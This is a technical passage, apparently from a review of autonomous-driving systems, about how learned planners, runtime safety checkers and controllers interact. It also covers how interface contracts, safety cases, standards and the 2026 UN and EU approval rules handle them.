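The first test changed the car's position or heading at the entry to a junction, on turns that the planner normally passed. A sideways shift of 5 cm caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. A rotation of 4° toward the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and the study's own planner fail 5 of 27. A third planner, WA-JEPA, was not harmed by a rotation toward the inside, but failed 14 of 44 turns after a rotation toward the outside. The planners recover from a small shift, but each corrects heading errors too weakly on one side.

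On turns that had failed, they rotated each plan before the controller received it. The rotation equalled the difference between the car's heading and the human driver's, typically 0.7° in AlpaSim and 1.8° in Odyssey. This rescued 7 of garage's 10 failed turns in AlpaSim, 9 of 19 for their own planner, and 20 of 42 failed turns by three planners in Odyssey. Any disturbance might have put a few cars on a better path by chance, so they also tried rotations of the same size in a random direction, which rescued 0, 2 and 1 respectively.

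The rescue shows that these plans lacked a small rotation, but not whether the network or the controller was at fault, since turning the plan inward would also compensate for a controller that runs wide. Swapping the controller helps separate the two causes. In Odyssey, Gao and colleagues gave their planner a controller like AlpaSim's, and it passed half as many turns and failed on a different side. They tested only one planner from one training run, but the result means that a pass rate on turns measures the planner and controller together.

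A developer can also replace the planner and keep the rest of the system. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception frozen and connected sixteen conventional planners to it in HUGSIM, each passing six waypoints to the same controller. Nine scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of 436 scenarios. In 31 of these, the best conventional planner completed the route with the same perception, so the information needed to avoid the crash was available, but UniAD's planner did not use it well.

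This fits what Aghajanzadeh and colleagues saw in CARLA, where UniAD detected other road users and predicted their movements well but made little use of the results in planning. Both planners hit a car in another 131 scenarios, and the swap does not show why. Look suggests repeating the test with the simulator's true object positions in place of UniAD's detections. If a crash then disappears, that would point to perception; otherwise, the planner or the controller would be the more likely cause.

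## Checks and fallbacks between planner and controller

Some developers put a component between the learned planner and the low-level controller to accept, alter or reject each plan before the car carries it out. This component can be much simpler than the planner, because checking whether a plan would cause a collision is easier than finding a good plan. It may hand control to a simpler driving system when a plan fails the check, enforce a safe distance calculated by a formula, or search for a better plan close to the original.

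### Switching to a simpler driver

Control engineers use the name Simplex for a system in which a complex controller drives most of the time, a simple and trusted controller stands by, and a switch decides which of the two acts. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the rule as

u = u_nom if u_nom is admissible, otherwise u_safe

Here u_nom is the planner's command and u_safe is the fallback's, which keeps to the lane and slows down.

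A command is admissible only if the fallback could still keep the car safe afterward. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s toward a stopped truck 14 m away. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop, and the switch acts every half second. If the switch accepts another half second at 10 m/s, only 9 m will remain, so it must reject that command even if the planner would brake hard enough in the next cycle.

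*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system tested on San Francisco roads, with a planner that learned from 300 hours of human driving. The planner receives detected objects and a detailed map instead of camera images. A rule-based layer checks whether the car can physically drive each plan, whether the plan obeys traffic rules, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a plan fails, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the remaining one closest to the learned plan.

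Vitelli and colleagues measured the layer's effect in a closed-loop simulator built from recorded drives. They counted driving as passive when the car was behind the human driver's position and more than 5 m/s slower.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
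| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The car drove a little over 150 miles on the road with human safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the time. The simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would give 0.7 collisions over that distance, so the drive was too short to confirm the rate. Vitelli and colleagues do not report how often the safety drivers stepped in.

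In simulation, the collision rate stayed close to zero even when the planner had learned from less than 50 hours of driving. That lets developers test immature planners more safely, but also hides the planner's faults. The layer also missed some failures. In one simulated scene, the planner had brought the car close to the dividing line, which no rule prohibited. An oncoming car then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer leave a comfortable gap.

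A system that reacts to every suspicious plan may switch back and forth too often between the learned planner and the fallback driver. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by basing each switch on several recent checks. Its monitor predicts the next three seconds to look for collisions and missed stop signals, and also checks whether the car has stalled. With the settings for UniAD, the fallback driver takes over when at least four of the last five checks find a collision or a missed stop. Control returns to the planner after 20 clean checks in a row. The fallback driver steers around static obstacles and sets its speed with a car-following formula.

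Argus raised the Bench2Drive driving score from 44.6 to 68.6 for UniAD, from 43.3 to 67.0 for VAD and from 39.3 to 60.2 for TCP. But its car-following formula uses a "comfortable" braking rate of 20 m/s², about two and a half times what ordinary tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. Bench2Drive's simulated car has far more grip than a real one, so some of the late braking that worked in simulation would fail on a real road. Argus's safety proof assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of the car's motion.

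### A formula for safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS defines safe distances and the response a car owes when a distance becomes unsafe. The minimum distance to a vehicle ahead is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

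or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the vehicle in front and ρ the response time. The formula assumes a bad case in which the car behind accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the vehicle in front brakes at b_max.

If both drive at 15 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s², the minimum distance is

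7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 26 m

When the gap is smaller than the safe distance, the car behind must brake at b_min or harder once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the car cannot see far enough.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) summarises the claim that there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves with a theorem prover that the rule for distance along the road prevents collisions. The proof holds for a car that behaves like the model. If a wet road limited the car in the example to braking at 3 m/s², it would need 36 m, and the 26 m gap would no longer be enough.

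A distance rule can make a car brake, but it doesn't specify how the car should continue afterwards. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested an RSS braking layer around the planner SparseDriveV2 on 160 routes of Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations. The driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the success rate fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. In dense traffic, other drivers will often move into a 26 m gap and force the car to brake again.

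### Repairing the plan

A checker can also look for a better plan. In the simplest version, rules generate candidate plans, and a rule-based scorer chooses among these and the learned plan. Ghosh and colleagues combined their learned planner LAD with a rule-based planner in this way. On InterPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles and traffic to nuPlan scenes, the rules alone scored 72, LAD alone 40 and the combination 74, so adding the learned plan to the rules raised the score by only two points.

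Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution (CLRE) goes further and reshapes the plan itself. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, leave the learned planner unchanged. CLRE receives its waypoints for the next three seconds, its forecasts of surrounding traffic, its estimate of the lane boundaries, and the route. It then works through these steps:

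1. Refinement. CLRE searches for a sequence of accelerations and curvatures, within limits of 2.5 m/s² for acceleration, 6 m/s² for braking and 5 m for the turning radius. The search minimises a weighted sum of costs for leaving the planned path, approaching predicted traffic or solid lane boundaries, exceeding the planned speed and changing commands abruptly. Progress toward the target point lowers the total.
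2. Several starting points. Stopping behind a parked van and passing it can both be locally best, and a search ends at whichever lies near its start. CLRE therefore starts from eight different motions, such as following the plan, braking or moving sideways. It also reuses the previous cycle's solution, both as a further starting point and as it stands.
3. Box-clearance test. At 12 moments over the three seconds, CLRE places a rectangle around the car and one around every predicted road user. It rejects any candidate whose smallest gap is below 5 cm and picks the lowest-cost candidate that remains. In one scene, the lowest-cost candidate overlapped a pedestrian's predicted box by 30 cm, and the candidate that replaced it had a clearance of 96 cm.
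4. Fallback. If every candidate fails, the car follows the centreline of the route at the speed it had when the fallback began. It continues until a candidate passes again.
5. Speed limit. A forward radar measures the distance d to the nearest object that the car is approaching, and CLRE caps the speed v so that 0.4·v + v²/8 ≤ d − 2, in metres and seconds. This allows for a response time of 0.4 s, braking at 4 m/s² and a final gap of 2 m. An object 20 m ahead caps the speed at 10.5 m/s.
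6. Braking. The brake command grows in proportion to the excess speed. If the radar's estimate of the time to collision stays too short for several control steps, the car brakes fully.

### What CLRE changed on Bench2Drive

Hu and colleagues tested CLRE with VAD on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, and with UniAD and another planner, DriveTransformer, on 11 routes each.

| Planner | Driving score | Route completion | Success rate | Collisions |
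|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 42.26 → 55.89 | 55.69% → 71.51% | 20.91% → 28.64% | 117 → 97 |
| UniAD | 30.34 → 40.81 | 58.97% → 61.00% | 0% → 9.09% | 17 → 9 |
| DriveTransformer | 39.20 → 52.30 | 85.40% → 71.14% | 9.09% → 9.09% | 20 → 5 |

The driving score gain with VAD is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.1 to 17.2 points. Collisions per kilometre fell by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the car also drove further. Some of the improvement came from getting VAD to move at all. On one route, VAD planned a zero-length path, braked fully and never left its starting position, while CLRE completed the route.

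The results for the other two planners are preliminary. With 11 routes, a success rate of 9.09% means one successful route. DriveTransformer collided much less often, but this may be partly because it covered less of its routes.

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of CLRE and reran VAD on the first 36 routes.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
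| Full CLRE | 63.57 | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the reward for progress | 53.13 | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without the box-clearance test | 58.30 | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| Without the radar limit, fallback and new braking | 61.59 | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |

The box-clearance test has the clearest benefit. Without it, the car drove almost the same distance but had seven more collisions. The radar limit and the proportional braking made the ride smoother, as the 95th-percentile jerk was a third higher without them.

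The reward for progress added about 10 points to the driving score, but with four times as many collisions per kilometre. Hu and colleagues point out that a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of a route. Even so, a developer who tuned CLRE by driving score alone would choose the version with the higher collision rate.

CLRE is not yet fast enough for a car. It adds 100 ms to VAD's 132 ms per step, and the simulator pauses while both run. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 2.3 m in that time. CLRE also keeps the controller supplied with each planner. For VAD, this is normally the Bench2Drive controller, which sometimes steers toward the target point instead of along the planned path. Unless Hu and colleagues switched off that rule, the car may have driven some paths that the box-clearance test never checked.

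### When one fault defeats both plan and check

Suppose a planner produces a dangerous plan in 1% of difficult scenes and a checker misses 5% of dangerous plans. If these failures are unrelated, about 5 dangerous plans get through in 10,000 difficult scenes. But if half of the dangerous plans arise because the planner's perception missed a pedestrian, and the checker uses the same perception, at least 50 get through.

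CLRE has this weakness because the box-clearance test uses VAD's forecasts. If VAD misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian has no box and every candidate can pass. If VAD predicts that the pedestrian will wait, the test accepts a plan that drives past. The radar is independent of VAD's perception, but it covers only a corridor ahead of the car, so it may react only very late to someone approaching from the side.

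VAD produces several possible forecasts for each road user, and CLRE tests only the most likely one. In an offline check, Hu and colleagues required clearance from every forecast with a probability of at least 10%. The share of cases in which no candidate passed rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so they kept the weaker test. A compromise would be to require only that the car could still stop in time whichever forecast came true, as in the Simplex example. The full three-second plan would not have to suit every outcome, because the car will replan long before the three seconds are over.

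Look tested conventional planners that used an explicit collision check with UniAD's perception and forecasts. The best one beat UniAD's own planner by 19 points in scenes with a stationary car and by 18 in scenes with an oncoming car. It gained nothing in scenes where another car steered at the test car, because UniAD did not predict the turn.

CLRE also depends on the route. It measures progress in a straight line toward the target point, which can bring back the target-point shortcut. If the point lies beyond a corner, 15 m ahead and 15 m to the left, driving 10 m straight on counts as 7.1 m of progress, while driving 10 m diagonally across the corner counts as the full 10 m. The penalty for leaving the planned path normally counteracts this, but CLRE reduces that penalty when the plan covers little distance. When the planner stops before a corner, the target point therefore has more influence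 over the direction.

A wrong route could cause errors in every part of CLRE except the radar. If the route leads down a closed ramp, the learned planner may follow it, the refinement counts driving down the ramp as progress, and the fallback follows the ramp's centreline. The box-clearance test stops the car only if VAD detects the cones as objects. The radar stops it only if a cone or barrier gives a usable return.

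*AutoAgent0* provides evidence that improving the checker's perception helps. It puts rule-based checks around SparseDriveV2, then adds a stage that cross-checks camera and lidar detections, and finally adds manoeuvres for getting past an obstacle. The table gives results on Fail2Drive.

| Version | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With plan checks and a cautious fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
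| With cross-checked detections as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with true object positions | 0.110 | 90.3% |

Cross-checking prevented collisions and avoided unnecessary interventions. It still performed worse than the version given true positions, which suggests that perception limits the checker more than its rules do.

Some checks use only the planner's output. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors whether a planner's trajectory agrees with its written description of the manoeuvre. This can catch a planner that describes a stop and then drives on. If the planner overlooks a pedestrian, though, the description and the trajectory may still agree, and the check would miss the error.

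Waymo's deployed cars have a separate, AI-based onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This is a reason to check the planner's output, but the same concern applies to a checker that uses AI.

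The layer may not be fully independent of the planner either. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same part of the model generates the trajectories and the signals for validating them. Neither post reports how many plans the layer rejects or how many dangerous ones it misses. If a car mistook a coned-off freeway lane for an open one, a plan to use it would not break any physical limit, or any law that such a layer could recognise. It is unknown whether the layer flagged any of the plans that led into closed lanes.

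### False alarms and hard braking

Wang and colleagues measured Argus's accuracy by counting a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. Precision is the share of takeovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of violations that a takeover preceded. Averaged over the three planners, precision was 0.639 and recall 0.942, so more than a third of the takeovers were unnecessary. They also varied the takeover rule for UniAD on ten routes:

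| Flagged checks needed for a takeover | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 60% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 20% |

A jumpy switch interrupts good driving, while a slow one lets dangerous plans through.

False alarms would make up a larger share of takeovers on ordinary roads than in Bench2Drive, which puts a hazard on every short route. At Argus's average accuracy, 100 violations come with 94 correct takeovers and about 53 false ones. If violations were 100 times rarer over the same distance and the number of false alarms stayed the same, there would be about one correct takeover for every 53 false ones. This estimate is pessimistic because quiet roads would probably also cause fewer false alarms.

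The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a car at 15 m/s brakes unnecessarily, and the driver 15 m behind, at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s². If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14 m. The second car needs 38.6 m but has only 29 m, so it hits the first. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², it stops in 37.5 m and the second car has enough room to stop.

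A checker should therefore brake only as hard as the hazard requires. SafetyNet's rule of choosing the safe alternative closest to the learned plan helps with this, and uncomfortable braking became much rarer with it. CLRE's radar limit is less gradual because it applies only while the gap to the object ahead is shrinking. If two cars travel at 10 m/s with a 10 m gap, the rear car has no speed limit from the radar, but as soon as the front car slows slightly, the formula caps the rear car's speed at 6.6 m/s.

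*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that an overly cautious monitor can freeze the car and that frequent emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions. It recommends that developers report what triggers a safety layer, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and infractions.

### When stopping is not safe

A stationary car can be in danger on a freeway, in the middle of a junction or on a railway crossing, and it can block an ambulance. Argus treats an unexplained stop as a hazard and takes over to drive around whatever blocks the road. This reduced stalling by 75% on Bench2Drive. But Argus recognises only stop signs and red lights as reasons to wait, so it might drive off while a police officer is holding traffic.

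The recovery manoeuvres in *AutoAgent0* include passing an obstacle, creeping forward and reversing. A general-purpose vision-language model picks a manoeuvre, and rule-based checks accept it or send it back for revision. The manoeuvres raised the success rate from 74.0% to 83.4%, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because passing an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Picking manoeuvres at random raised collisions to 0.210 per route and gave a slightly lower success rate than the cautious fallback. The language model takes seconds to answer, which may be acceptable behind a parked lorry but not in a live freeway lane.

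Getting past an obstacle may also require breaking a rule that the checker enforces. When the rule-based planner that Ghosh and colleagues built detects a blockage, it lowers its penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against traffic, so the car can cross a centre line to pass a broken-down vehicle. A false detection would loosen the same rules when the car should obey them.

The check has to cover where a plan ends as well as the path there. If traffic has stopped just beyond a railway crossing, a plan that halts on the tracks passes a box-clearance test because it keeps a safe distance from every vehicle. The checker would detect a conflict only once a train appeared in the forecasts, when the car might have no room to move. A better rule rejects any plan that enters the crossing unless there is space to leave it. If the car is already on the tracks, the fallback has to drive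 off them instead of braking.

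## How the interfaces affect the safety case

Even with a checker behind the learned planner, a developer has to make a safety case for the whole car. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of new UN rules, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to bring to market.

A safety case usually divides one large claim into smaller claims about the parts. Suppose the large claim is that the car never touches a parked vehicle as it passes. With invented numbers, the developers might support it with these claims:

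- Every plan leaves a gap m of at least 0.5 m to each vehicle that the cameras detect.
- The car stays within e = 0.3 m of its plan.
- The cameras place each parked vehicle within q = 0.15 m of its true position.

The real gap is then at least m − e − q, or 5 cm. Each team can have good evidence for its own claim and the conclusion can still be false. For example, the controller team may have measured 0.3 m on smooth paths that humans drove, but the network's plans are rougher. The planner team may have measured 0.5 m in a simulator where the car follows its plan exactly.

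Each claim holds only under certain assumptions, so the case also has to show that the output of one component meets the assumptions of the next. If A stands for a component's assumptions and G for its guarantee, the parts give

A_planner ⇒ G_planner and A_controller ⇒ G_controller

and the chain needs two more steps:

G_route ⇒ A_planner and G_planner ⇒ A_controller

Those two steps are the interfaces, and tests of single components provide no evidence for them.

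The safety argument is also partly circular. A learned planner works best near the positions it saw in training, so its guarantee assumes that the controller has kept the car there. The controller's guarantee assumes that the planner's output is drivable. This reasoning is still sound if each guarantee depends only on what happened one cycle earlier. The car starts in its lane, so the first plan is good. The controller then keeps the car near that plan, so the next plan is also good, and so on. After a single violation, the argument no longer covers anything that follows. The developers therefore need to document both the assumptions and how the car responds when one is violated.

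### An example contract

A contract records what the engineers of one component promise and what the engineers of the next component assume. This example uses invented numbers for a car that drives at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h) on dry roads. The first table covers the hand-over from the route planner to the learned planner.

| Item | Promise for the route planner | Assumption in the learned planner | Check while driving |
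|---|---|---|---|
| Target point, sideways | Within 0.5 m of the lane's centre | Within 0.7 m | Compare the route with the lane lines that the cameras detect |
| Target point, distance | 5 to 40 m ahead | 4 to 45 m ahead, as in training | Calculate the distance in every cycle |
| Command | Belongs to the same manoeuvre as the target point | The two agree | Compare a manoeuvre number attached to each |
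| Notice of a lane change | At least 8 s | At least 5 s | Divide the remaining distance by the speed |
| Closures | The route avoids closures reported over a minute ago | Any road may still be closed | Log every closure that the car meets on its route |

The second covers the hand-over from the learned planner to the low-level controller.

| Item | Promise for the learned planner | Assumption in the controller | Check while driving |
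|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Metres from the rear axle, left positive, at the time of the camera image | The same | Compare the start of the plan with the car's measured motion |
| Age of the plan | At most 0.2 s | At most 0.3 s | Subtract the image's time stamp from the clock |
| Braking | At most 4 m/s² | At most 4 m/s² | Calculate it from the waypoints |
| Sideways acceleration | At most 3 m/s² | At most 3 m/s² | Calculate it from the waypoints |
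| Change between plans | At most 0.2 m at the same moment | At most 0.2 m | Compare each plan with the previous one |
| Gap to road users | At least 0.5 m for 2 s | None | Compare the plan with where road users later were |

The safety case uses the gap to road users, although the controller does not. In return, the controller's engineers promise that the car will stay within 0.3 m of any plan that meets these limits. This promise is strongest when it rests on a proven bound on tracking error.

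Most interface guarantees are stricter than the assumptions that depend on them. The route planner gives 8 s of notice and the learned planner needs 5 s, which leaves 3 s for a delayed message or a car that is further along the road than the software estimates. The limits on braking and sideways acceleration have no margin, so a rounding error could push a plan over them.

The contract also has to state the road conditions. A plan that uses both acceleration limits at once needs √(4² + 3²), or 5 m/s², of grip. Dry asphalt provides about 7.8 m/s², but a wet road with a grip coefficient of 0.5 provides only 4.9, so the planner could send the controller a plan that meets the contract but needs more grip than the tyres have.

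Each failed check needs a response. If the plan is more than 0.3 s old, the controller could keep to the last path and slow down at 2 m/s². If the route planner gives less than 5 s of notice, the learned planner could stay in its lane and request a new route. That request needs a return message to the route planner, and the message could contain the blocked road's position and the time the car saw it.

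The drawback of very tight limits is that the controller rejects more plans. If one plan in 1,000 breaks a limit and the network plans ten times a second, the controller will reject a plan about every 100 seconds.

### What a network can meet only statistically

A few lines of code can enforce the braking limit, however badly the network was trained, by rejecting any plan that exceeds it. The same kind of check can cover the plan's age, its coordinates and its change from the previous plan.

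Code cannot fully check that a plan keeps a safe distance from road users, because it can calculate the distance to pedestrians the cameras detect but not to those they miss. Code also cannot always tell whether a plan is right to depart from a navigation command, since going straight on after a "turn left" command may be a mistake or a correct response to a blocked turn. For requirements like these, the developers can only measure how often the network fails to meet them.

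If a violation has probability p per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, developers need that chance to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that the planner meets a limit of one violation per million kilometres therefore takes 3 million kilometres of driving without a violation. If one violation occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres. A hundred cars each driving 300 km a day would cover 3 million kilometres in 100 days, but the count would restart from zero if the network were retrained.

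The formula assumes that the test kilometres resemble later use and that violations occur independently. Counting plans instead of kilometres overstates the evidence. At ten plans a second, an hour of driving gives 36,000 plans, but neighbouring plans are nearly identical.

Statistical guarantees can still support an argument about the whole chain. If plans come too close in 1 of 100,000 passes and the controller exceeds its error limit in 2 of 100,000, then at most 3 of 100,000 passes have either failure. This bound holds even if the same sharp bend causes both. But the two rates must come from the same kind of driving, and the controller's rate must come from tracking this planner's plans.

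Developers can also log near-violations, which are far more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents from UN meetings on vehicle rules, describes a European Commission paper of October 2026 that tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. Plan age or change between plans would need a similar test before being used as crash warnings.

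### One late instruction

A contract covers only the hazards that its developers thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, is a way to look for others. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as specified. The analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then diagram which components control which others and what feedback each controller gets, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and look for what could cause each one.

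The hazards of an instruction to take an exit include entering an occupied lane and nearly stopping in fast traffic. The method prompts the analysts to consider each action in several forms.

| Form of the instruction | Example | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car's lane ends and no instruction to leave it arrives | The car brakes hard at the end of the lane |
| Given when it is unsafe | The exit is closed | The car drives into the closure |
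| Too late | It arrives 45 m before the exit | The car cuts across or slows sharply |
| Too early | It arrives before a side street that precedes the exit | The car turns into the side street |
| Withdrawn too soon | The route changes halfway through the lane change | The car straddles two lanes |
| Kept too long | It remains after the exit | The car steers toward a point behind it |

When the late instruction arrives, the car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 45 m, or 3 s, from the exit, but a lane change with time to find a gap takes 5 s. To take 5 s over the 45 m, the car has to brake at 2.4 m/s² throughout, and it arrives at 3 m/s in a lane where other traffic drives at 15 m/s. If it changes lanes in 3 s instead, it needs a sideways acceleration of about 2.4 m/s². Both plans are within the example contract's limits on braking and sideways acceleration, so the controller would accept either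 one, and only the notice period rules them out.

The analysts then ask why the instruction came late and why the planner acted on it. The instruction may have been late because the route planner found a new route after a closure, the estimated position lagged behind the car, or a message waited in a queue. The learned planner may have acted on it because the command did not include a distance, and because people often add instructions to recordings after the drive to match what the driver did, so the training data contain no instructions that a driver was right to refuse.

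To address these causes, the route planner should send the distance to the manoeuvre with the command and drop any manoeuvre with less than 8 s left. The learned planner should drive past the exit when less than 5 s remain, and its training data should include such cases. A developer can test this by replaying approaches to an exit and delaying the instruction by one more second each time, until the car either drives past the exit safely or makes a dangerous move.

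STPA does not estimate how likely any of this is, so it cannot replace the statistical evidence. It also needs an accurate description of the control structure. If one network does both routing and planning, analysts can still list the car's unsafe manoeuvres, but they cannot trace a late exit to a particular message.

### What the standards ask

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval law for driverless vehicles, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. It covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse, under a separate term, operational safety.

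The industry's main standards divide the work in much the same way. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. A late exit instruction falls under ISO 26262 if a processor crash delayed it, and under ISO 21448 if the route planner correctly found a new route after a closure and sent it 45 m before the exit. A developer who worked only with ISO 26262 could miss the second case, since no component malfunctioned.

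ISO 26262 is the more specific of the two about hand-overs. Companies that develop parts of a system together have to agree in writing who is responsible for what. A supplier may develop a component before the car exists, based on stated assumptions, and the company that installs it has to check that those assumptions hold. The standard also requires an analysis of how changes affect the rest of the system. It predates most learned planners, and its methods suit components with complete specifications, which nobody can write for a task like driving sensibly through a junction.

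ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their safety requirements, training data and performance evidence. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating a whole automated driving system. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address but has no fixed pass mark. Developers who follow it are expected to keep the case up to date as the product changes.

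None of these standards contains a figure such as 5 s of notice for a lane change. Developers have to derive these numbers for their own car, and an assessor can compare them with the evidence only if the developers wrote them down.

### The rules for approval

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles in two votes, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition. Neither version covers driver-assistance systems.

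Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. For the global version, each country decides how to bring the rules into its own law. A country that cannot do so gives written notice of the reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

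The rules require an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers have to submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. In a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Fixed tests would have suited learned planners poorly, because these planners can pass a known set of scenes and fail on a small variation. But this approach makes the quality of the manufacturer's argument and the assessor's ability to find gaps in it much more important.

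The countries are still working out how to treat learned systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that they consider requirements for end-to-end driving because its decisions are hard to understand, its behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of an accident are hard to find. GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems on the agenda for a working-group session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Final proposals for amendments are due by January 2029, according to its summary of the group's plan.

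EU law covers fully automated vehicles in set areas, on set routes between hubs and in automated parking. Its definition of the driving task excludes "selection of destinations and waypoints", where waypoints are places on a trip, not the positions a neural network plans. A route planner is therefore at the boundary of the system that the manufacturer submits for approval. The application must still describe maps and positioning, functions outside the vehicle, the software architecture and the connections between components, so an assessor can ask what passes between the route planner and the system.

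The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), extends the manufacturer's safety management to its suppliers, for instance through contracts or "clear interfaces". Where automated parking relies on information from outside the vehicle, the manufacturer must ensure that this information stays available, compatible and secure. A contract like the example above could help meet such requirements because it defines "compatible" in measurable quantities.

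### When a part changes

Replacing the controller can invalidate evidence about an unchanged planner. For example, the predictive controller tested with DIVA exposed errors in the far end of the plans that had not shown up with the cruder PID controller. A safety case based on drives with the PID controller would not have covered those errors.

A new map supplier can change the route planner's commands without any change to the software. Suppose the old supplier labels a fork as a turn when the branch leaves the road at 30° or more, and the new one does so only at 45° or more. At a fork of 35°, the command changes from "turn right" to "go straight" although the route still goes right. The data format is the same and every value is valid, but the learned planner was trained on commands that followed the old rule and may now take the wrong branch.

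| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New controller | Tests of detection | Tracking error on the network's own plans, closed-loop driving, safety margins in the checker |
| New map supplier | Controller tests | Navigation compliance, behaviour at turns, errors between route and lane |
| Retrained planner | Controller tests on plans within the contract's limits | Every measured rate for the network's plans, closed-loop driving |
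| Heavier body or new tyres | Tests of detection, if the cameras did not move | Tracking error, braking limits, closed-loop driving |

Developers can save some of this work by testing the planner against the contract instead of against one controller. If the contract allows a tracking error of 0.3 m, they can push the simulated car up to 0.3 m off its plan and check that the next plans are still safe. The results then apply to any controller that meets the contract. The tests need several kinds of error, because a car that stays 0.3 m to one side of its plan and one that weaves 0.3 m to each side are both within the limit, but a planner may handle only one of them.

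According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), anyone who adds or modifies an element of a railway system, however minor the change, must show that it fits and interfaces correctly with the rest of the system. Applying this rule to a car whose software changes every few weeks is practical only if most of the checks run automatically.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI in cars that would cover data, testing and change control, so that each model update would not need a new approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. Manufacturers could then fix faults faster, but they would also have to judge which changes affect the safety case, and the map example shows that a dangerous change can look harmless.

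Simulated evidence needs the same care. A June 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. For example, a simulator that doesn't model tyre slip may be adequate for comparing routes through a junction but not for approving a new controller on wet roads.

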